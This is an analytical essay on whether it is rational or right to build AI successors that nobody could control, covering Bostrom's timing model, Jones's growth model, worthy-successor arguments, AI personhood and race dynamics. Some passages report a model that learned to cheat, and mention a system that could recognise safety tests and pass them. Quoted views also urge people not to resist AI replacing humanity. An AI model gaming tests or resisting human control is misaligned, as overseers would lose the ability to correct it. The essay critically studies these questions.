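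Bostrom proposed in 2014 that people should delay human-level AI until they had solved the control problem. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, replies that it can be rational to proceed before a problem is solved if there is good reason to expect a solution. When he wrote, the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Engineers had good reason to think they would make a battery that lasted for 600, so a town planner could choose sites for charging stations on that assumption. By contrast, nobody has any idea how to fetch a live tyrannosaur from the past, so it would be silly to start building cages for one.

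Agar thinks the control problem is like the battery problem because he expects machines to become capable agents gradually. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there. He argues that the first machines to form their own plans will probably be clumsy, so people will notice bad goals and correct them. If a floor-cleaning robot starts ramming people, engineers can reprogram it. He also expects many such machines to keep one another in check.

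He accepts that some risk of extinction will remain, and compares it to the risk of a morning jog. Jogging slightly raises the chance of a heart attack that day, but the benefits can make it worthwhile. He expects AI's benefits to include personalised cancer treatment and help with climate change and poverty.

This reply mostly denies that successors would be uncontrollable, and it justifies research better than it justifies switching on a superintelligence. An engineer who expects a car battery with a 600-kilometre range next year can sensibly plan new roads, but she shouldn't set off across 600 kilometres of desert with her current, shorter-range battery. Similarly, makers who expect to solve the control problem have reason to keep working and to build weaker systems, but not to act as though they had already solved it.

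Events since 2016 give Agar some support, because people did notice and stop OpenAI's clumsy agents, though it took them weeks. But Agar also expected programmers to "rewrite any offending lines of code", and they can't rewrite a neural network's aims that way. Nor can anyone measure progress towards controlling something more capable than people the way engineers can measure how far a car travels on each new battery.

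### Rational for whom?

A gamble can be rational for one person even if it is terrible for everyone else. Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live, and a superintelligence would give her another 1,000 if it turned out well but kill her at once if it didn't. If she cares only about the number of years she lives, her gain *B* is 1,000 and her loss *L* is 40, so she breaks even when *p*, the chance that it turns out well, is 40/1,040, or about 4%. She should therefore accept up to about a 96% chance of death.

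Most people would refuse, and they needn't be making a mistake, because a person may value her nine-hundredth year of life less than her next year. The table shows how her break-even point changes with the value she puts on later years.

| How she values extra years | Chance of success she needs |
|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 4% |
| Later years count slightly less (a curvature of 0.26, which Bostrom takes from health economics) | 9% |
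| Value rises with the square root of the years | 20% |
| Only the next 80 years count | 50% |

The calculation changes again if she considers other people, because a catastrophe would kill everyone but the benefits might reach only some. If only one person in a hundred received the extra 1,000 years, the average gain would be 10 years and the break-even chance for people as a whole would be 80%. For those sure of getting the treatment, it would still be 4%. Binder (2021) similarly found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more.

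Future generations can matter even more. Suppose the 8 billion people alive now each have 40 years left, and a trillion more would later live for 80 years each. A catastrophe would destroy about 80 trillion years of life. If success added 1,000 years for each living person and changed nothing for later generations, it would add 8 trillion years, and the break-even chance of success would be 91%. But if everyone born later also lived for 1,040 years, the break-even chance would fall to about 8%.

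These figures are based on the assumption that people must build now or never. If they could wait a century and build something safer, most of those later generations would still benefit, and mainly people alive today would lose out. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, on a view that counts future people, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

### Bostrom's risky operation

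In his 2026 paper, Bostrom sets future generations aside and asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive now. Others have compared building it to playing Russian roulette. He thinks it is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately therefore gives a higher life expectancy than never launching it if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance of catastrophe. This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The limit depends heavily on how many years success would add, and would fall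 to 33% if success added only 20.

Published estimates of the risk are much lower than 97%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites estimates of 20% from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. In a 2023 survey of researchers, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that AI could outperform people at every task.

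But these estimates cover futures in which people keep control as well as those in which they don't. Someone who puts the overall risk at 20%, thinks control is as likely as not, and sees a 5% risk even with control must put the risk without control at 35%. That is far below Bostrom's limit, so if extra years for living people were all that mattered, uncontrollability alone wouldn't rule out building. Ruling it out would take something like the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. At a 99% risk, launching gives an expected 14 years of life, compared with 40 without it.

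Makers can also wait while safety research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's model, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year before launch. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die in the meantime and lose an 80% chance of a very long life, also a loss of two points. The gain and the loss almost cancel, and the best delay is about eight months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delays for other cases.

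| Yearly cut in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Valuing later years less usually means waiting longer to launch. If each year counts 3% less than the one before and research makes no progress, people facing a 50% risk from launching should never launch. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, they should launch at once. Bostrom adds that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the wait.

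He thinks safety research would advance fastest once researchers had the finished system to study, so in many versions of the model the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. But makers can pause at that point only if they can keep the finished system contained, which they couldn't do with an uncontrollable one. His model of safety testing also assumes that a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time, but a system that recognised the tests might pass them all. The advice to pause late therefore doesn't apply to an uncontrollable successor, though the 97% limit still does, because it depends only on how long people would live with and without superintelligence.

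In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores future generations, most of what living people want, and their consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

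The surgery comparison is weak on consent, because surgeons ask their patients first. A gamble might be good for people and still be wrong to impose on them. Bostrom says his analysis leaves out other important factors and doesn't support any particular policy by itself. Häggström calls this disclaimer a way of avoiding responsibility, but it means Häggström's objections count more against acting on the calculation than against the calculation itself.

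### Jones on wealth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how great a risk of extinction people should accept for a different benefit, faster economic growth. He starts from what Americans spend to avoid risks of death, which implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times an average person's yearly consumption.

In Jones's simple model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year that people use it. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, so the 1% risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so people should use AI. As they get richer, they value a year of life more relative to consumption, and they should stop when it is worth ten times their annual consumption. If the risk were 2% a year, the loss would be 12% from the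 start and they should never begin. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

The stopping point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, which economists call logarithmic utility, people facing the 1% risk should use the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer if they survived, but would run a one-in-three chance of extinction. If wellbeing has an upper limit, they should stop much sooner. With a standard measure of risk aversion set at 2, that would be after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

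Jones also works out the largest one-off risk that would be worth taking. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth, with death rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At the higher levels of risk aversion, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because people soon have nearly all the wellbeing money can bring. Longer life doesn't lose its value this way, so halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk to more than a quarter. Makers who could offer much longer lives would therefore have a stronger case than those who could offer only wealth, who would need to be very confident that a successor they couldn't control would be safe. The case for longer lives would be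 weaker if people could get the same medicine from less capable AI systems that they could still correct.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings unlimited wealth but no medical gains, and risk aversion is 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation lives longer too.

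Jones's model leaves out safety research that might make waiting worthwhile. Houlden's ‘The AI Dilemma’ (2024) extended the model to include a pause, and corrected results from 2025 show that pausing is sometimes best. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's risk is the same. He acknowledges that many people feel otherwise. If they are right that the end of humanity would be worse than the sum of the individual deaths, the acceptable risk is lower than the figures in his table.

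## Could successors be worth creating for their own sake?

Bostrom and Jones asked what people would gain or lose from a successor, in years of life or in wealth. Other writers think a successor might be worth making even if it did nothing for its makers, because its own life would be valuable. Moravec's comparison with children and the Cosmists' reverence for artilects both suggest this, but makers couldn't use either to judge which successors would be valuable enough.

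### Worthy successors

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, runs a podcast series and invitation-only meetings about what he calls a "worthy successor". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes this as an AI so far beyond humans that people would want it to replace them. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said at one meeting that AI could just be a tool that helps humans flourish, Faggella told him he was brave to have come.

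Faggella's main criteria for a worthwhile successor are that it is conscious and that it can keep extending its own powers, which he calls "potentia". The title of his interview with the cosmologist Martin Rees, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, makes consciousness the deciding criterion. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, reads him as arguing that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro finds the argument compelling but disagrees with it.

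Consciousness matters here because a successor that felt nothing couldn't have a life that went well or badly for it. But a conscious tyrant that spread across the galaxy and enslaved every mind it met would satisfy both of Faggella's criteria. To exclude it, Faggella would need another criterion about what the successor does with its powers.

### Succession and descent

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who pioneered reinforcement learning, argues that succession is coming whether people like it or not. He gave Dwarkesh Patel four reasons in a 2025 interview:

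1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Clark (2023), in *Import AI 340*, describes Sutton as seeing machines as coming after humans rather than opposing them. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Sutton as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist" the succession.

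Even if all four steps are right, they support only a forecast, and Sutton needs a separate reason to welcome what he predicts. He has pointed out that humans succeeded many earlier forms of life, and said it is arrogant to think that the human form should last for ever. That may well be arrogant, but past successions show only that the later forms survived, and people wouldn't welcome a plague of rats just because the rats would outlive them.

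Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, took a similar view in an argument with Elon Musk that the New York Times reported. Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete until the best won, and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. The charge is fair against anyone who thinks a mind matters only if it has human DNA, but not against someone who asks what the winner's life would be like, because a mind can be excellent at winning without having any other merit.

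Musk now sounds closer to Page. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes a post in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing more to do. Many readers took him to mean that superintelligence should replace humans.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs deserve indulgence because they are our descendants, and in Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he says he means this literally. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is any later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it to. Human evolution has long worked mainly through culture, and AIs are inheriting as much of that culture as they can. Evolved creatures tend to indulge even very different descendants, though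 they are wary of even similar rivals. Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from us, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely.

A reader replied that people care about particular people and about humanity, and rarely about descendants simply as descendants. Hanson's theory may explain why parents are indulgent, but a habit that evolution favoured isn't automatically a good one. His own standard, which counts harm to other descendants, also excludes the worst cases, because human children are our descendants too and an AI that killed them would do very badly by it.

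In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that successors could benefit their makers just by existing, because people's lives have more meaning if human-like lives continue after they die. A novelist who expected humanity to end next year might lose interest in her book. If artificial offspring would read books and write their own, she would have a reason to finish it. On this argument, makers have a reason to build successors they will never control, but only if those successors are enough like humans to carry on something humans care about.

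### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) goes further, giving a six-premise argument that people should eventually bring about their own extinction.

1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish, including consciousness, love and creativity.
2. They will find it comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy.
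3. The resulting creatures could have much better lives than humans and use fewer resources.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, so whatever sustains humans can't also sustain these creatures.
5. If people can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if doing so changes who will exist.
6. Humanity could die out in relative comfort, as each generation had fewer children or made artificial ones instead.

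Shiller concludes that once people can make such creatures, they should let humanity die out and leave its resources to them. He rules out force and suicide, and doesn't think anyone should be stopped from having children. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty or only the "good and decent thing" to do.

Shiller defends the fifth premise by comparing it to a more familiar one. Most people think it would be wrong to keep heating the climate for a small economic gain. Yet a different climate policy would change who met and had children, so the people who suffered later would not have existed without the policy that harmed them. The policy must therefore be wrong because it leads to a worse-off population than another policy would, not because it makes particular people worse off than they would have been. Shiller says that if we have a reason not to leave a worse-off population behind,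 it is hard to deny that we have a similar reason to leave a better-off one.

One might object that this argument would justify too much. A couple may have good reason to wait a month to conceive if they would then have a healthier child, but it wouldn't follow that they should raise a spaniel instead if spaniels were happier than children. Shiller can answer that a spaniel will never write a novel or fall in love, whereas his creatures would have everything that makes a human life valuable. If that were true, the objector would have to explain what their lives would still be missing.

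He considers three suggestions. The first is that imperfection gives human life its depth. He replies that makers could give artificial creatures whatever obstacles were best for them, and that humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery by luck. The second is that people could perfect themselves instead. He thinks it will be easier to design a new creature than to repair a body that didn't evolve to be repaired, and even a perfected human would need food and space. The third is that humans add to the diversity of the world. He replies that artificial creatures could vary far more than humans do.

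Even if the fourth premise is true, the argument gives hardly any reason for human extinction, though it might justify a much smaller human population. Suppose, with invented figures, that the resources for one human life worth 50 could instead sustain four artificial lives worth 90 each. If the artificial creatures get everything, each human life's worth of resources yields 360. If humans keep 1% of the resources, the average falls to 356.9, a loss of less than 1%. Shiller allows that a token number of humans could remain for the sake of diversity.

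The first two premises matter most for the argument from uncontrollability. Shiller says there is "something selfish" about the fear of creatures too clever to predict and control. But his case assumes that makers can decide whether their creatures will die, gamble or fail at love. No one has ever had that much control over a mind by shaping it. For example, when OpenAI's engineers tried to train a model to solve hard problems, the model learned to cheat on impossible ones.

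Shiller also calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that people could ever know whether they had made a conscious mind. If they couldn't know, they might leave the planet to machines that felt nothing.

### When is an unaligned AI a good successor?

In 2018 Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, asked which unaligned AIs would make good successors. He called an AI aligned if it tries to do what its operators want. An unaligned AI was a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 100, a good successor must be worth more than 90.

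He guessed that unaligned AI might make up for about 25% of the value people would lose by failing to align it, but said more thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90%. At 25%, an average unaligned AI would fall far short of his standard, though a particular one might still meet it.

*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* explains Christiano's distinction between deserving moral consideration and being morally desirable as a successor. A tiger, for example, deserves not to suffer, but that doesn't make it a good successor to humanity. Christiano worried that compassionate people would go from believing that AIs' welfare matters to accepting whatever AIs chose to do. Makers will be able to train AIs to seem sympathetic, which would make this mistake easier. He thought people were too quick to compare AIs to their children, when they could just as accurately compare them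 to corporations. An automated PepsiCo that spread through the universe maximising profit might have moral value, but that isn't obvious.

Christiano still thought some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and illustrated this with a plan he called implausible. People would simulate a planet on computers until a civilisation evolved there, test whether its members were kind to strangers, and give them control if they were. These beings wouldn't be trying to do what humans wanted, but they would have evolved in much the same way as humans. He doubted that small differences, such as a slightly smaller planet, would make their lives less valuable.

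The thought experiment shows that a being can be good without serving its makers, but not that training a neural network would produce such a being. The simulated beings would have evolved as humans did, and their makers would have tested them first. Christiano himself preferred an aligned AI because people could decide later whether to hand over control, whereas they couldn't take control back from an unaligned one.

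### A universe with nobody in it

Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, published on their book's website, that they care about minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like their own. They would regard a future locked into present-day human values as dystopian. They object to building superintelligence in a hurry because they expect it to kill everyone alive and destroy what defenders of succession hope for.

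One reason they give is that a superintelligence might not be conscious. Even if it were, it probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with other flourishing conscious minds. It would also be likely to take all the resources within reach, leaving none for any other civilisation. They call this a cosmic paradox of tolerance, because people who want a strange and varied future can't give absolute power to a mind that would make everything the same.

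Soares illustrates the point with a parable about engineers who aren't worried about their AI because they value complexity and expect it to have complex goals. The AI becomes superintelligent, burns every human and every nearby alien for fuel, and fills galaxies with puppet shows. The shows are complex, since no two puppets ever say the same thing, but nobody watches them and the AI has no feelings of its own.

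The parable is a good reply to people who would accept any successor with sufficiently elaborate aims. It isn't evidence that a rushed superintelligence would behave this way, since how one would turn out by default is still disputed. But defenders of worthy successors can't rely on that uncertainty, because their reason for building a successor is that it would be good.

People who want to create successors for their own sake also have less reason to hurry than Bostrom, who wants to save people alive now. If the aim is for a wonderful being to exist, one made 200 years from now would be just as wonderful. The universe would be without such a being for a little longer, but its makers would have two centuries to learn which minds are conscious and how to shape them.

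### The people already here

Even a wonderful successor might wrong the people it replaced. A landlord may not evict a family simply because another family would enjoy the house much more, since the first family's right to stay doesn't depend on how much they enjoy it.

The forum post *Alignment and succession* makes a similar point, that people may protect themselves and their lineage without first proving that humans are objectively valuable. One reader replied that this is close to saying might is right, which would favour a stronger successor anyway. If people instead name something that makes humans valuable, he said, they have to admit that a successor might have more of it. But the family in the house would have the same claim if it were weak, so its claim doesn't depend on might. The reply works better against someone who says that humans must control the whole future, including galaxies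 they will never visit, because a right to stay in one's home isn't a right to every empty house.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that people should consider human extinction if human lives contain more suffering than pleasure, or if humans do more harm than good to animals. That would support leaving Earth without people, but it isn't a reason to build successors.

Shiller's gradual version respects people's claims better than the others, because each couple would decide whether to have children. But if the choice is free, some couples will have children, and humanity will shrink without disappearing. His restrictions would also be hard to enforce on an uncontrollable successor, which could ignore his ban on force if it wanted the farmland sooner.

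Nobody has asked most people what they want. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a large AI laboratory told her humanity's permanent disempowerment under a hopefully benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option. She found that many people in San Francisco regard this outcome as one of the better ones. They can accept it only for themselves, not on behalf of a farmer in Peru who has never heard of the plan.

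Replacing people with enhanced humans doesn't avoid the problem. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the term hides how many people reject replacement by AI but still want to become posthumans who take over from biological humanity. The difference between AI and posthuman successors matters a great deal to those who expect to become posthuman, but someone who wants to remain human and raise human children could be displaced by either.

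### What the makers still have to control

None of this shows that a successor must be useful to be worth making. According to premise 3 of the argument from uncontrollability, building a successor is rational only if its makers can justifiably expect it to serve one of their ends. Defenders of worthy successors have a good case against this premise if it covers only ends such as wealth or safety, but they can accept it if it also covers creating a valuable being. Either way, they must show that makers could justifiably expect the being to be valuable.

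A laboratory that could neither command nor recall its system might still have reason to create it for its own sake, if the laboratory had good evidence that the system was conscious and that shaping had made it kind. The worthy-successor defence therefore requires makers to be able to shape the system, but not to command or correct it. Supporters of the defence may even be glad to give up command, as good parents are when their children grow up.

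Someone could avoid this requirement by holding that every superior intelligence is worth creating, whatever it is like. De Garis comes close to saying so, and so does Page if "the best" means whichever intelligence wins. But anyone who holds this view would have to welcome the galactic tyrant, and perhaps the maker of the puppet shows.

More kinds of machine would count as a worthy successor than as a faithful servant. A successor could prefer music to medicine, or care about things no human has thought of, and still have a very good life. But it is harder for the makers of a successor to know whether they have succeeded. A laboratory can check whether a servant brings the right medicine, but it may not be able to tell whether a successor feels joy, because a machine that felt nothing might describe joy as convincingly as one that felt it.

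### If successors are persons

A being whose life is valuable enough to justify creating it would probably be a person with moral claims of its own, which raises a dilemma for its makers.

1. If they control a successor that is a person, they wrong it.
2. If they leave it uncontrolled, building it is reckless.
3. They must either control it or leave it uncontrolled.

So they shouldn't build successors that are persons.

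Sutton accepts the first premise but rejects the second. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves and that people should not resist their rise.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson accepts the conclusion and bases a policy on it. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argued that because people decide what robots are like, they should make only robots to which they owe nothing. By "slave" she meant a possession that works for its owner, not an enslaved person. Under this policy, a laboratory could continue to command and correct its machines without wronging them.

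Bryson and two colleagues also opposed making machines legal persons. Citing them in *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) writes that if a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell injured pedestrians to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing. He says governments recognise corporations as legal persons because it is convenient, and human beings because they matter morally. He thinks neither reason yet justifies recognising AI systems. He also warns against the "android fallacy" of assuming that a machine has moral agency because it behaves socially.

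But the law can't settle whether a machine is a person in the moral sense. Roman law treated slaves as property, though they were persons. Bryson's policy also requires makers to know what they are making. If a mind capable of running a hospital and designing new drugs turned out to be conscious, its makers might have created a person by accident.

The philosopher Steve Petersen rejects the first premise. In *Designing People to Serve* (2012), he argued that makers could permissibly create persons who want to do the work people need done. A robot that loved doing laundry would be following its own desires. Nobody would have to threaten it, and its makers would not have taken another life away from it.

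In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that an AI with human-like moral standing should have appropriate self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers gave it. They imagine a conscious space probe designed to want to dive into the Sun for a scientific mission. The probe goes happily, but they think its makers have wronged it by making it value its own life so little. They also advise against creating systems whose moral status is unclear, because people might mistreat persons or make sacrifices for mere tools.

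Wolfhart Totschnig challenges the second premise. In *The problem of superintelligence: political, not technological* (2019), he doubted that a superintelligence would keep the goal its makers gave it, and thought that attempts to control it might provoke the catastrophe they were meant to prevent. He thought the task was to establish peaceful coexistence with another intelligent being. Leaving a superintelligence uncontrolled needn't be reckless if it and people can agree on how to live together. But such an agreement, like Brin's plan for rival minds, works only if someone can punish a breach, and people might be unable to. And if a superintelligence wouldn't keep the values its makers gave it, they couldn't rely on shaping its values to make it a worthy successor.

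In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) consider safety measures such as confining, deceiving, watching, altering and shutting down AI systems, each of which would raise serious ethical questions if done to a human. They conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between protecting people from AI systems and protecting the systems themselves, and recommend looking for measures that serve both aims.

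| Author | Does controlling such a successor wrong it? | Is it reckless to leave it uncontrolled? | What makers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Yes, if people treat it as a slave | No | Accept succession |
| Bryson | Makers should ensure the question never arises | Makers should keep control of their machines | Build only tools |
| Petersen | Not if it wants to serve | Makers can shape it to serve willingly | Shape its desires |
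| Schwitzgebel and Garza | Yes, if they design it to be servile | Its freedom carries a risk | Respect its freedom, or don't create it |
| Totschnig | Control would probably fail | Not if the two sides can coexist | Seek a political settlement |
| Long, Sebo and Sims | Some safety measures might | Safety still matters | Look for measures that serve both sides |

The first premise is too simple, because different kinds of control affect a person differently. Suppose the system that a laboratory built to end malaria is a person. Giving it orders might be no worse than employing a doctor, if it could refuse or resign. Pausing it overnight and restarting it with its memories intact might be like anaesthetising someone without her consent, which is serious but doesn't kill her. Deleting it would be much worse, and retraining it until it wanted something else would be close to brainwashing. People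 also restrain one another when they have good evidence of danger and a fair procedure. So the laboratory might be entitled to pause the system in an emergency, even if it had no right to own it.

That doesn't help if nobody could pause the successor. The makers of an uncontrollable successor could only shape it, so the dilemma depends on whether shaping a person wrongs her.

### Making someone want to serve

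Petersen is right to distinguish shaping from coercion. Coercion works against what someone already wants, as when a guard locks a prisoner in, while shaping helps determine what someone wants in the first place. Before the shaping happens, there is nobody to coerce. Every mind has to get its first desires from somewhere. Humans evolved a taste for sugar and a fear of death without choosing either, and few people feel enslaved by them.

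A person can be wronged without being coerced. Suppose parents raise a daughter to believe that her only purpose is to please her brothers. She grows up cheerful and never tries to leave, so no one has to force her to stay. We would still say that her parents had wronged her, and we would count her contentment as part of the evidence. The designer of a successor could instill such a belief far more thoroughly than parents could.

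Petersen can reply that the daughter already had other capacities, which her upbringing stunted, whereas the laundry robot never had a different self to stunt. If the makers hadn't given it a love of laundry, they would have built some other robot or none. Bostrom made the same point about parents who partly choose which person will exist. This is a good answer to the complaint that shaping leaves the robot worse off. It doesn't answer Schwitzgebel and Garza, who object that the space probe's makers created a person with moral standing like ours and designed it to treat its own life as nearly worthless. That could be wrong even if the probe's only alternative was never to exist.

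Makers could try to avoid the wrong by shaping a successor to be decent instead of servile. The malaria system could care about patients, enjoy its work and think its own life mattered too, and it could be free to question all of this as it learned more. Most good parents want something similar for their children. But the freer the system is to revise its values, the less its makers can be sure it will keep the ones they gave it. Parents can accept that uncertainty because other people can restrain a grown child, but nobody could restrain an uncontrollable successor.

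## Do rivals give a reason to build what no one could control?

A laboratory might accept that nobody could control a successor and still say that holding back is pointless, because a rival will build one anyway. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race for this reason, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Vinge and de Garis made similar forecasts about rival governments.

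The forecast that a rival will build a successor gives the laboratory a reason to build one only if it matters who does. The laboratory might expect to control or shape the successor better than its rival would, or it might fear what the rival would do with one.

Abstaining can also gain some time. The MIRI researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

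### Two countries in a race

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race to build a superintelligence or hold back. In this invented example, a country gets 10 if it races alone, 5 if both hold back, 0 if both race, and −5 if it holds back while the other races. If either races, there is a probability *q* that people lose control, and then both countries get −100 instead. The table shows what a country gets on average.

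| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | −5 − 95*q* |
| Race | 10 − 110*q* | −100*q* |

A country gains by racing against a restrained rival only if 10 − 110*q* is more than 5, so *q* must be below about 4.5%. Below that figure, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer joint restraint.

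Above 4.5%, a country should hold back if its rival does and race if its rival races. A racing rival has already exposed everyone to the risk, so joining the race adds no danger and keeps the country from coming second. In this situation, which game theorists call a trust dilemma, joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, because neither country can gain by changing course alone.

How much trust a country needs depends on the risk.

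| Chance of losing control (*q*) | What a country gets by racing alone | How likely the rival must be to hold back before restraint is the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.8 | Racing is always better |
| 5% | 4.5 | 90% |
| 10% | −1 | 43% |
| 20% | −12 | 19% |
| 50% | −45 | 5% |

If *q* is 100%, everyone gets −100 whoever builds, so a country gains nothing by building first. The example assumes that losing control is a disaster. If an uncontrolled successor might turn out well, a rival gives a country a reason to build only if the country has good evidence that it could shape the successor better than the rival could.

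### When racing adds to the danger

So far, the risk has been assumed to be the same however many countries race. In practice, competition may raise it, because each side moves people and money from control research to making its systems more capable.

Suppose a lone builder has a 10% chance of losing control, but the chance rises to 20% if two countries race. If its rival is building, a country now gets −20 by joining in and −14.5 by staying out. If its rival holds back, it gets −1 by building and 5 by holding back too. Restraint is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, and "they will build it anyway" becomes a reason to stay out and let the rival work more slowly. With these payoffs, joining a race never makes sense if it adds more than five percentage points to the risk of losing control.

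The result is less reassuring if the risk from a lone builder is very low. If the risk is 2% with one builder and 10% with two, each country wants to build only if the other doesn't. Each may then start building in the hope that the other will back down.

### The Manhattan Trap

Some American writers and officials have called for a new Manhattan Project to build superintelligence before China does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for this race are also reasons to avoid it. They grant two assumptions: that the first country to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They then identify three dangers of racing.

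One danger of racing is war. If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear forces, China would have a reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The United States could avoid an attack if its rivals hadn't noticed the project's importance, but then they wouldn't be racing. It could try to keep the project secret, but a rival could see the data centres and their electricity use. Or the rivals might not attack because they expected to win the race, but then they would be so close behind that nobody would have time to be careful.

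Another danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that a decisive advantage makes it more likely. Other countries would keep up if AI improved gradually, so the winner's system would have to improve very suddenly to gain such an advantage. A system able to defeat any army could also defeat its makers' army, and they would have little time to develop new methods of control.

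The third danger is that, even if control succeeds, the few people in charge of the superintelligence would have overwhelming power over their own country. Americans might lose the democracy they had meant to defend, even if they beat China.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. But they concede that fear of a rival can make building look rational. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build, and a 20% chance that China will build if they don't. If they regard a Chinese victory as no better than extinction, they will build. For the same leaders to hold back, an agreement would have to bring the chance that China would build below 10%.

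An agreement would need inspections, and arms treaties often fail because inspections reveal military secrets as well as violations. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem with superintelligence, because building it would take enormous data centres that inspectors could tell apart from most civilian ones, and no country's economy yet depends on superintelligence. They admit that inspection would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use far less computing power. A shorter version of their argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), adds that countries will tolerate weaker inspections if they think a race would be worse. Likewise, in the table above, the trust a country needs falls from 90% to 19% as the risk rises from 5% to 20%.

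### Who would have the power?

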